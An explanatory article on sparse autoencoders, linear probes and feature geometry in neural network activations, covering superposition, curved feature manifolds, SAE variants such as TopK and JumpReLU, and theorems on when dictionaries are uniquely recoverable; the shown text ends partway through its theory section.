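# Sparse autoencoders and feature directions: what they recover of the concepts and geometry in neural network activations

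## Activations, features and directions

A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes with them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work, want to know which combinations of activations represent which concepts, such as a sentence being in French or a photograph containing a dog. Most of their methods assume that each concept has its own direction in the space of activations. Linear probes read a concept from a weighted sum of the activations. Mean differences subtract the average activations for inputs without the concept from the average for inputs with it. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are small networks trained to reconstruct the activations from a few active units out of a very large set. The assumption fits many concepts well but others badly, since the days of the week form a circle and colours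 shade into one another.

### What an activation is

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers of fixed length. In GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, the list has 768 entries. The vector then goes through a stack of layers. Each layer holds attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token's vector at a time. These components don't overwrite the vector. They compute something from it and add the result, so that, in the notation of the blog post *mechanistic interpretability part 4* (2025),

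x(after the layer) = x(before the layer) + the sum of the component outputs.

This running sum is the residual stream. From here on, an activation is the vector at one layer for one token (or, in an image model, for one image patch). GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, so a 1,000-token text produces 12,000 residual-stream activations, each a point in a 768-dimensional space.

In theory, the individual entries of that vector have no special meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour. In practice some entries do stand out, which Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* provisionally attributes to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales its updates entry by entry. Inside the MLP, individual entries have separate roles by design, because each one passes through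 a nonlinear function on its own. Researchers call these entries neurons.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

It would be convenient if each neuron answered to one concept. Some do: Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point to neurons in the image network InceptionV1 that detect curves. In large language models, they add, such clean neurons seem rare. Many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, as when one neuron fires both for cats' legs and for cars. (Some researchers now argue that neurons are readable after all.)

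Neurons can become polysemantic in more than one way. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest. If two features each have their own neuron and their directions are rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the directions remain at right angles and no information is lost. Training can also put two features on one neuron by chance, even when there are enough neurons for each to have its own. Or the network may have more features than neurons, so some must share. Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes in a real model, so a polysemantic neuron is weak evidence for any one of them.

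### The linear representation hypothesis

If concepts don't line up with neurons, they may still line up with directions. The linear representation hypothesis makes an activation x a sum:

x ≈ z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_M a_M, with only a few of the zᵢ different from zero.

Here aᵢ is the fixed direction for feature i, and zᵢ is the strength of that feature on the current input. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title". The features with non-zero strength would include tennis, each of the two players, a championship match, an event in England and a decisive victory. Features for cats or algebraic geometry would have strength zero. The strengths can be arbitrarily complicated functions of the text, but the activation must be a linear function of the strengths.

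The idea that features are directions goes back to word embeddings, which are vectors for single words. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Elhage and colleagues offer a reason to expect this. A network mostly multiplies vectors by matrices, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in one step if that feature is a direction. A feature represented in a more complicated way would take several steps.

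Chris Olah, who co-wrote the toy-model paper, conceded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that its definition of the linear representation hypothesis had conflated two claims. The first is that every feature is one-dimensional. The second is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense: when two are present their vectors add, and when one is more intense its vector gets longer. Olah was responding to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024), which rejects the first claim and keeps the second. He thinks the second is more fundamental, and that most interpretability work could continue with little change if the first were false.

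The hypothesis has passed at least one test that it could have failed. Researchers trained a small transformer on move sequences from the board game Othello and found that a nonlinear probe could recover whether each square was black, white or empty, while a linear probe could not. Olah predicted that a linear probe would work given the right features. Neel Nanda, in a comment on the web version of the toy-model paper at the Transformer Circuits Thread, reports that it did. The model plays both sides in turn, and it represents squares as "my colour" or "opponent's colour". Editing the activation along those directions also changed which moves the model made. This is good evidence, but whether a representation counts as linear depends on which features one asks about, and the hypothesis is hard to refute if its defenders can choose new features after a failure.

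### More features than dimensions

A space of 768 dimensions has at most 768 directions at right angles to each other, but a language model surely represents more than 768 features. Under the superposition hypothesis, the network stores the extra features by using directions that are not quite at right angles, which causes some interference between features.

For example, three features in a plane could have directions 120 degrees apart: a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). We read a feature by taking the dot product of x with its direction and setting negative results to zero, as the common nonlinear function ReLU does. The dot product of any two directions is −0.5, so each active feature lowers the dot products for the other two by half its own strength.

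| Strengths of features 1, 2, 3 | Activation x | Raw readings | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the readout recovers it exactly, so three features fit into two dimensions without loss. When two are active at equal strength, each reads as half its true value. If one is less than half as strong as the other, its reading is zero. These errors come from the simple readout. A decoder designed for at most two active features could find which pair of directions x lies between and solve for both strengths. But when all three are active at equal strength, as Shi and colleagues point out, their sum is zero. This is the same activation as for no features at all,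 so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

So the scheme is worthwhile when features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active and so they are rarely active together. It also works much better in high dimensions, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

The idea of superposition predates 2022 and draws on compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. In that year, Elhage and colleagues showed that training produces superposition in a toy model. The model compresses a vector x of n feature values into m < n dimensions with a matrix W, and is trained to reconstruct them as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where b is a learned offset. In the synthetic training data, each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. Each feature's reconstruction error is weighted by its assigned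 importance.

With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on the sparsity S. When features were always active, the model stored the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions. In a larger run with 400 features and 30 dimensions, features formed opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. Each feature had a fixed share of a dimension that depended on its shape (two thirds for the triangle above).

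Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI replicated the basic results of *Toy Models of Superposition*, so the effect is well established in toy models. It is less clear how far it carries over to real networks. The paper tentatively suggested that superposition would generalise but that the neat polygons might well not.

### Rays, flat subspaces and curved manifolds

The toy model is built on the assumption that a feature is a single number. The paper promised an appendix on features with more than one dimension, but Olah acknowledged in a 2024 note for Anthropic that it never appeared. Later work requires a few feature shapes that the toy model leaves out.

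A ray is the set of points za for one direction a and all strengths z ≥ 0. Under the hypothesis as written in the formula above, each feature is a ray. A flat subspace is the set of all points formed by adding multiples of a few fixed directions. One direction gives a line through the origin, and two give a plane. In this field, a manifold is a low-dimensional and usually curved set of points on which the activations for one concept lie. The term implies more smoothness than anyone has checked. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) call the term "partly convention" and "partly hope".

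A manifold's intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point on it, and its ambient dimension is the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains it. Neither is the same as the width of the activation vector, which is 768 in GPT-2 Small for every concept. The circle of points (cos θ, sin θ) has intrinsic dimension 1, because one angle fixes the position, and ambient dimension 2, because it lies in a plane but no line contains it. The helix (cos θ, sin θ, θ/10) also has intrinsic dimension 1, because θ alone still fixes the position, but its ambient dimension is 3. Plotting only its first two coordinates would show a circle and hide which turn a point is on. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work by Adam Yedidia, which found that the vectors GPT-2 uses to mark a token's position in the text form a helix.

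Bhalla and colleagues generalise the hypothesis to include such shapes. In their version, an activation is a sum of points, one from each of a few active manifolds. The original formula is the special case in which every manifold is a ray. The number of dimensions a manifold spans can now differ from the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it, which for a circle are two and one.

A cloud of points in a plane should count as a two-dimensional feature only if it can't be split into simpler features. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might be an example of the first kind, and dog breeds, with one direction per breed, might be an example of the second. A circle with points all the way round can't be split in either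 way. Its coordinates are far from independent, because knowing cos θ leaves only two possible values for sin θ, and rotating the circle doesn't help because it produces the same circle.

A ring of points on a plot doesn't show whether the network uses one continuous feature or several separate ones. Shi and colleagues describe toy models by Lucas Prieto and others in which one-dimensional features that are correlated in the data form clusters and cycles much like those in language models. Olah suggests looking for continuity. If the representation of "midnight on Tuesday" lies between those of Tuesday and Wednesday, that favours one continuous feature over seven separate ones.

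### What a linear probe shows

A successful linear probe does not prove that a concept is a line, though people often treat it as proof. For example, the seven days of the week could sit at equal distances around a circle of radius 1. The dot product with the direction that points at Wednesday would then be 1 for Wednesday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, −0.22 for Monday and Friday, and −0.90 for Saturday and Sunday. A threshold of 0.8 would separate Wednesday from the other days without error. The same method works for every other day, so seven linear probes would all succeed, even though their seven directions lie in a two-dimensional plane.

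The probes miss how the days of the week are arranged. Tuesday and Thursday get the same score on the Wednesday direction, and no other single direction puts the whole week in order. Olah describes a probe as picking out one point of the manifold and the ray through it. That is enough for detecting Wednesdays. More broadly, he argues that probe results support the claim that features behave linearly but leave open whether they are one-dimensional.

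A linear probe's failure is just as easy to over-interpret, because a probe can score poorly on a feature that is present and usable. Shi and colleagues analyze two sparse features stored in opposite directions along a single dimension. The best linear readout explains half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are, while a ReLU readout approaches perfect recovery as they become rarer.

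### No list of true features

Nobody has a list of the features that a real model uses, which makes all of this harder to sort out. There is also no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues tried three definitions and leaned towards properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, though they admitted this was slightly circular. They used synthetic data because they had no ground truth for real features.

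The list of features may also be extremely long. By 2024 Anthropic had trained a sparse autoencoder that found 13 million features in one of its Claude models, including features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods. Claude also had information about individual coffee shops and street corners there, so Olah guessed that at least a hundred times as many features were still missing. Peng and colleagues ask how anyone would recognise the correct list, since the true number of features is unknown and the directions found depend on the training data.

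For now, researchers rely on partial tests that measure different things. In synthetic data the true features are known, but only because someone chose their shape in advance. Human labels provide a reference for real models, but only for concepts that somebody thought to label. A method can reconstruct activations almost perfectly and still divide them into the wrong features, since many different sets of directions may fit the same points. The most direct way to check whether a direction affects a model's output is to change an activation along it and observe the result. In the week example, this test could succeed for all seven days without revealing that they form a circle.

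## How the methods find directions

A researcher who has labelled examples of a concept can compute a direction for it in seconds. When there are no labels, a method has to find many directions at once from the activations alone, and someone then has to work out what each one represents.

### Directions from labelled examples

Suppose we take a few hundred true statements and a few hundred false ones, and record a model's activation at one layer at the end of each statement. The simplest candidate for a truth direction is the difference of the class means,

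d = μ₊ − μ₋,

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the averages for the true and the false statements. The dot product of d with a new activation gives that activation a truth score. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used this method on Meta's LLaMA-2 models.

A mean difference needs no training, but it picks up everything that differs on average between the two classes. Using pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept helps, because the subtraction cancels whatever the two prompts share, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. But it can't cancel side effects of the edit. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) reports mean differences for six concepts that all pointed in much the same direction, because each contained a strong signal that someone had modified the prompt. Trained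 probes for the same six concepts were nearly perpendicular. In the model Qwen3-235B, their average cosine similarity was 0.05 in absolute value (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). The probes may have found structure that the mean differences missed, as the paper concludes, but the low cosines are weak evidence on their own, because two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are also nearly perpendicular.

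The usual trained probe is a logistic regression. It computes the probability that the concept is present as

p(x) = σ(w·x + b), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Training adjusts the weight vector w and the offset b to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average over all examples of −log p when the concept is present and −log(1 − p) when it is absent, where p is the probe's predicted probability that the concept is present. The trained w is the concept's direction. The problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local solution. With thousands of weights and few examples, the probe can overfit, so researchers usually add a penalty on large weights.

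In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced these probes to measure how well a linear classifier can predict the class from each layer's activations. In the image classifier ResNet-50, probe error fell from 99% on the raw input to 31% at the last block. In a small, untrained digit classifier, the random layers alone cut probe error from 8% to 2%. A low probe error therefore shows that the information is present in a linearly readable form, but not that the network learned to represent it.

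Probes can also score well by using shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will give the right answer when copied into a run without reasoning. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained new probes on the shuffled labels. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, the real probes averaged an AUROC of 0.84 and the control probes 0.55. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Position therefore explains only a small part of the real probes' score.

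### Why the two methods disagree

The mean difference and the logistic probe can give very different directions from the same labels. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain why with an example from brain recordings. Suppose one sensor measures a signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and a second measures only the heartbeat. The class means differ only at the first sensor. But the best classifier subtracts the second sensor from the first, with weights (1, −1), which removes the heartbeat. Anyone who read the weights as a map of the signal would wrongly conclude that the second sensor records it.

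In one numerical example, two classes have means at (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0). Within each class, the first coordinate has variance 1.02, the second has variance 0.15, and their covariance is −0.30. The mean difference is (3, 0), but the best weights for separating the classes are proportional to (1, 2), so the second coordinate gets twice the weight of the first even though it carries no class information on its own. The class means are 3.0 within-class standard deviations apart when projected onto the mean difference and 4.6 apart when projected onto (1, 2).

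The general formula for the best weights, when both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix Σ, is

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋).

This is Fisher's linear discriminant, from 1936. It reduces to the mean difference when activations vary equally in all directions, which real activations don't. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) reports that logistic probes in language models behave almost like Fisher's discriminant. Multiplying w by the covariance matrix of the data goes back the other way, giving what Haufe and colleagues call the activation pattern. In the example, this pattern is again proportional to (1, 0).

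Across 150 of the probes on reasoning states, the median cosine between a probe's weights and its activation pattern was only 0.30 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The pattern and the mean difference were almost the same vector (cosine 0.99). The weights also changed more when the researchers retrained a probe on different questions.

The logistic weights are usually better for detecting a concept in data like the training data, since they cancel noise. The mean difference more faithfully describes how the activation differs when the concept is present. Marks and Tegmark argue that logistic regression tilts away from the true feature direction whenever another feature's direction overlaps with it, which superposition would make common. In their tests, mean-difference probes generalised about as well as the alternatives, and edits along the mean-difference directions changed the models'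 outputs more.

All this makes it hard to interpret the cosine between two probes. Two weight vectors can point in quite different directions and still give nearly the same scores, if they differ mainly in directions where the data hardly vary. Ying and colleagues instead use

uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv),

with Σ now the covariance of all the test data. This is just the correlation between the scores that probes u and v give to those data. They trained probes on one dataset, tested them on another, and compared each with a reference probe trained on the second. The correlation predicted the test AUROC well in every setting (R² of at least 0.93), while for the ordinary cosine R² fell as low as 0.06. When the reference was a mean difference instead of a logistic probe, the fit was worse, at 0.79.

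### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the oldest common method that doesn't need labels. It subtracts the average activation and finds the direction in which the activations vary most. Then it finds the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix.

PCA finds whatever varies most in the chosen data, which need not be the concept of interest. Marks and Tegmark built each of their datasets so that little besides truth varied, and true and false statements separated clearly when they plotted the first two components. When they took activations from the last word instead of the full stop, the top components sometimes captured the word itself, and statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false.

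PCA can't recover features in superposition, because it finds at most as many directions as there are dimensions, all at right angles. It also uses only the correlations between pairs of coordinates, so it misses structure such as the edges in images. In the 1990s, Bruno Olshausen and David Field computed principal components for patches of nature photographs and for images with the same frequencies but scrambled phases. Scrambling the phases destroys the edges, but the two sets of components looked identical.

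PCA recovers the circle of weekdays from the previous section quite well. The seven equally spaced points vary only within the plane of the circle, so the first two components span that plane and a plot of them shows the circle. But the points vary equally in every direction within the plane, so the two axes are arbitrary and neither has a meaning of its own.

### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

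Olshausen and Field were looking for a better account of vision. Many neurons in the primary visual cortex, called simple cells, respond to an edge at one place and one angle, and PCA on photographs produces nothing similar. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tried a different assumption: that a few elements out of a large set are enough to describe any one image. They wrote an image patch as a weighted sum of learned patterns and minimised

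squared reconstruction error + λ × (a cost for spreading activity over many patterns).

One of the penalties Olshausen and Field tried was the sum of the absolute values of the weights, now known as the L1 penalty. They trained 192 patterns on patches of 16 × 16 pixels from ten photographs of the American Northwest. Most of the patterns became small edge detectors much like simple cells. The method allowed patterns that weren't at right angles to each other. It also allowed more patterns than dimensions, a case explored in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997).

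Sparse coding is slow because it requires a separate optimisation to find the weights for each new image. A sparse autoencoder replaces this optimisation with one pass through a small network. The primer in *Position* (2025) cites work from 2011 and 2014 in which such networks learned features such as edges from images.

In 2023, two groups reported success with language models. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked mainly on the residual streams of two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Towards Monosemanticity*, worked on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer. Both groups built on an earlier report by Lee Sharkey and colleagues. Before that, other researchers had applied slower forms of dictionary learning to language models.

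Bricken and colleagues had tried the classic methods too, but preferred the autoencoder for two reasons. It scales to very large datasets (they used 8 billion activations). They also worried that the classic methods were too strong and might extract features the model couldn't access. An autoencoder's encoder resembles an MLP layer, so the model can plausibly extract any feature the encoder can. This seems reasonable, but a one-step encoder can misread mixtures that a search would separate correctly, as the simple readout did with three features in a plane in the previous section.

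### A sparse autoencoder by hand

A sparse autoencoder has M latents. For an activation x, the encoder computes the strength of each latent,

zᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·(x − b) + cᵢ),

and the decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

x̂ = b + z₁a₁ + … + z_M a_M.

Here aᵢ is the atom of latent i, the direction it adds when active. The vector wᵢ determines when it is active, cᵢ sets how strong the evidence must be, and b is an offset shared by the encoder and decoder. Together the atoms form the dictionary, and M is usually much larger than the length of x. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on their 512 neurons. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise, on average over many activations,

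|x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + … + z_M).

The first term is the reconstruction error, the second is the L1 penalty, and λ sets the trade-off between them. The atoms must keep length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by making the atoms longer and the strengths smaller. Cunningham and colleagues used the same vectors for reading and writing (wᵢ = aᵢ), while Bricken and colleagues let them differ.

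A small example in two dimensions uses a dictionary of four atoms pointing right, up, left and down, with wᵢ = aᵢ, b = 0, every cᵢ = −0.2, and λ = 0.4. The input is x = (2, 1).

| Latent | Atom | Dot product with x | After adding cᵢ | Strength after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | −2 | −2.2 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, −1) | −1 | −1.2 | 0 |

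The reconstruction is 1.8 × (1, 0) + 0.8 × (0, 1) = (1.8, 0.8). The squared error is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 and the penalty is 0.4 × 2.6 = 1.04, so the total loss is 1.12.

With cᵢ = 0 the strengths would be 2 and 1 and the reconstruction would be perfect, but the loss would be higher, at 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. So training with an L1 penalty favours the worse reconstruction, an effect called shrinkage. For a single latent whose correct strength is s, the loss is (s − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = s − λ/2. Every active latent is therefore too weak by λ/2, and features weaker than λ/2 get a strength of zero.

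The same loss can favour different atoms. Suppose features 1 and 2 often occur together in the proportion 2 to 1, and we replace the fourth atom with one that points along (2, 1), which is (0.89, 0.45) at length 1. If the encoder keeps latents 1 and 2 at zero, the new latent alone can represent x with strength 2.04 and a loss of only 0.85. The dictionary now has an atom for a combination of two features, and we can't tell from the loss that this is a mistake.

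In real training, some latents stop firing altogether. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset these dead latents to match activations that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. They also looked for a single measure of an autoencoder's quality but didn't find a satisfactory one. Researchers usually report two measures, L0 and explained variance. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input (two in the example). Explained variance is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared reconstruction error to the variance of the activations. It is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for a method that always outputs the average activation.

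### What the variants change

The L1 penalty is a substitute for directly limiting the number of active latents. Researchers can't put that number in the loss because it changes in whole-number jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. The main variants get around this problem in different ways. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) credit TopK to Gao and others, BatchTopK and Matryoshka to Bussmann and others, and JumpReLU to Rajamanoharan and others.

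TopK drops the penalty that causes shrinkage and keeps only the k largest latents for each activation. This lets the researcher set L0 directly instead of searching for a suitable λ. But every token gets the same number of latents, whether it is a comma or the last word of a complicated sentence.

BatchTopK lets the number of latents vary between tokens. For a batch of n activations, it keeps the n × k largest latents across the whole batch, an average of k per activation, so a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one. During training, the latents kept for one token therefore depend on the other tokens in the batch. After training, a fixed threshold estimated from the training data replaces the ranking and removes this dependence.

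JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold θᵢ, learned in training. Values below the threshold are set to zero, and values above it pass through unchanged. An ordinary ReLU can suppress weak false readings only by lowering the bias cᵢ, which also weakens the true readings. JumpReLU avoids this because its threshold affects whether a latent is active but not how strong it is once active. The penalty is proportional to the number of active latents, and training uses an approximate slope near each threshold.

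With the original four atoms, a second input of (0.3, 0) shows the differences. The table lists the strengths of latents 1 and 2; the other two are zero throughout.

| Method | Input (2, 1) | Input (0.3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1, λ = 0.4 | 1.8, 0.8 | 0.1, 0 |
| TopK, k = 1 | 2, 0 | 0.3, 0 |
| BatchTopK, k = 1 on average | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, θ = 0.5 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

TopK loses a real part of the first input and uses a latent on the second, where there is almost nothing to reconstruct. BatchTopK and JumpReLU reconstruct the first exactly and activate no latent on the second. Leaving out the 0.3 is good only if it was noise rather than a weak feature.

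Matryoshka autoencoders, named after the nested Russian dolls, address feature absorption, which has the same cause as the combined atom above. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for cities and another for Paris. On the word "Paris", activating one latent is sparser than activating both, so training can build the city direction into the Paris atom and switch the city latent off there. The city latent then fires for every city except Paris. A Matryoshka autoencoder orders its latents and requires the first small group to reconstruct the activation alone, then a larger group that includes the first, and so on up to the full dictionary. The training loss adds up the errors of all these reconstructions. If the city latent is in the first group and the Paris latent isn't, the city latent has to fire on "Paris". As a result, the full dictionary usually reconstructs activations somewhat less accurately.

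### Transcoders and crosscoders

Two variants of the sparse autoencoder keep the sparse latents but change what the decoder produces. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output. Its latents approximate a step of the model's computation instead of describing a single state, which helps researchers trace how features in one layer produce features in the next. A crosscoder reads the activations of several layers at once and reconstructs all of them. Each latent has one strength but a separate atom for every layer, so a feature that persists through ten layers can take up one latent instead of ten. Researchers also train crosscoders on the same layer of two models, such as a model before and after fine-tuning. If a latent's atom is close to zero for one model, the latent may represent something that only the other model represents. Researchers need to check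 such cases, because the sparsity penalty can also push an atom towards zero.

### How latents get names

Training produces numbered latents without descriptions. Researchers usually interpret a latent by looking at the texts on which it is most active. They can also remove it or add its atom to the activation, and observe how the model's output changes.

One of the clearest cases in Cunningham and colleagues' paper is latent 556, which fires mostly on apostrophes. It also fires more weakly on other punctuation, which someone looking only at the top examples would miss. When the researchers removed the latent, the prediction for "s", the usual token after an apostrophe, fell most. The latent doesn't fire on apostrophes in words like "we'll" and "don't", which other latents cover.

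Nobody can read through thousands of latents in this way, so researchers use language models for it. Cunningham and colleagues followed a procedure from OpenAI. A language model first gets text samples on which the latent is active and writes a description. It then uses the description to predict how active the latent will be on other samples. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations. GPT-4's descriptions of the first five latents from one layer of a Pythia model give an idea of typical results:

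| Description (shortened) | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of personal names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5; more weakly, personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

The highest-scoring description covers several unrelated things. The score measures how well a description predicts the latent's activity, so a latent that mixes concepts can score well if its description lists them.

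On average, the latents scored higher than single entries of the activation vector, random directions and principal components. The advantage was large in early layers and almost gone in the last. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that latents in late layers may be easier to explain by their effect on the output, which the procedure does not use. That is plausible, but the autoencoders may also work less well in those layers.

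Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. These scored 0.87 with a newer scoring method, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. If latents can get good names even when their atoms are nearly random, a good name is poor evidence that the atom is a direction the model uses.

### The assumptions that all of them share

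These autoencoders differ, but their decoders all output a sum of atoms, each multiplied by a strength. Bhalla and colleagues point out that this design comes directly from the linear representation hypothesis, in which each concept is a ray. Each latent has one direction, so activating it more strongly can only move the reconstruction further along that direction.

A latent's strength in a sparse autoencoder is also never negative, so a scale from cold to hot that passes through zero needs two latents with opposite atoms. Olshausen and Field's weights could have either sign, and so can the scores from a linear probe or a principal component.

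Finally, only a few latents should be active at once. The loss or the selection rule enforces this for the whole activation, and nothing in the training treats latents 1 and 2 as two coordinates of one feature.

The four-atom dictionary, with all offsets at zero, can reconstruct the circle of weekdays perfectly. With Wednesday at (1, 0), latent 1 fires on Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, latent 2 on Thursday, Friday and Saturday, latent 3 from Friday to Monday, and latent 4 on Sunday, Monday and Tuesday. No day needs more than two latents. An automated description of latent 1 might well be "the middle of the week" and score well, but none of the four descriptions would mention a circle. A larger dictionary could have one atom per day. For Thursday, the L1 penalty would then apply to a single strength of 1 instead of two strengths that add to 1.4, so the loss favours splitting the circle into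 seven latents.

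## Theory: what can be recovered in principle

Suppose the linear representation hypothesis is exactly right, and every activation is a sum of at most K feature directions from a dictionary of M. An autoencoder is trained only on the activations, so it can find the true directions only if no other dictionary fits the activations equally well. This is provably the case when features are sparse and their directions are well separated. If features are curved, many dictionaries fit, and the details of the training loss determine which one the autoencoder learns.

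### When a sparse dictionary is unique

"Unique" here means unique up to order and scale, because no amount of data can determine the order of the atoms, or whether an atom is long with small strengths or short with large ones.

If only one feature is ever active at a time, each activation lies on the line of one feature, and we can find each feature's direction by finding these lines. With two active at a time, activations that share the same two features span a plane. The plane for tennis and England meets the plane for tennis and France in a single line, which is the direction for tennis. Proofs for larger K (the number of features active at once) use the same idea with higher-dimensional subspaces.

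This breaks down if two different combinations of features give the same activation. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, assume that this never happens for combinations of up to K features. Put differently, any 2K directions must be linearly independent, so that none of them is a combination of the others. Three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane pass for K = 1 but fail for K = 2, because a₁ + a₂ = −a₃. (If strengths can't be negative, as in a sparse autoencoder, that particular clash disappears.)

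Under this condition, Hillar and Sommer proved that enough data determine both the dictionary and the strengths. Any method that reconstructs the data exactly with at most K atoms per activation must then have found the right atoms. One version of the theorem uses K + 1 random activations for every possible set of K features. For 1,000 features taken five at a time, that is about 50 trillion activations, while Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion. The theorem doesn't show that this many are needed, so smaller samples may well work.

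Nobody can check every set of 2K atoms, so theorists often use a simpler measure, the coherence μ, which is the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms in the dictionary. If μ < 1/(2K − 1), each activation has at most one description with K atoms or fewer, and a simple step-by-step search finds it. The limit is 1/3 for K = 2 and 0.016 for K = 32, which is about the typical cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions. The largest cosine among thousands of atoms is much higher than the typical one, so this condition is practically out of reach for real autoencoders.

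Weaker conditions also guarantee uniqueness, but *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that researchers know little about whether trained dictionaries satisfy them. It also argues that a one-step encoder may be too weak to find the right feature strengths even with the right dictionary.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that minimizing an autoencoder's training loss recovers the true features in the limit where two features are almost never active together. The proof requires that no two feature directions have a positive dot product. A space of d dimensions can contain at most 2d such directions, so the result covers only mild superposition.

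### Three theorems about atomic features

The classical theorems assume that M and K are known. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) does not require M to be known and identifies the smallest set of features that fits. Peng and colleagues study what a dictionary of the wrong size learns, which is the usual case in practice. They proved three theorems with help from AI and verified them in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

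All three theorems assume that each activation is exactly a sum of at most K features with non-negative strengths. The matrix A of feature directions must also satisfy

|Av| ≥ γ|v| for every v with at most 2K non-zero entries,

for some fixed γ > 0. This means that no group of up to 2K directions comes close to cancelling out. The number is 2K because two descriptions with K features each can differ in 2K places.

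**Uniqueness.** The inputs must also include every set of K features occurring together, in proportions so varied that no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces contains all the resulting activations. Then the true dictionary is the only one with M atoms that can describe every activation exactly using at most K atoms at a time. Any exact dictionary needs at least K atoms for some activations, and one with fewer than M atoms in total needs at least 2K for some.

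Peng and colleagues illustrate this with a person who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, that person would also need a word for "no sidewalk", so the vocabulary is no smaller and the description is longer.

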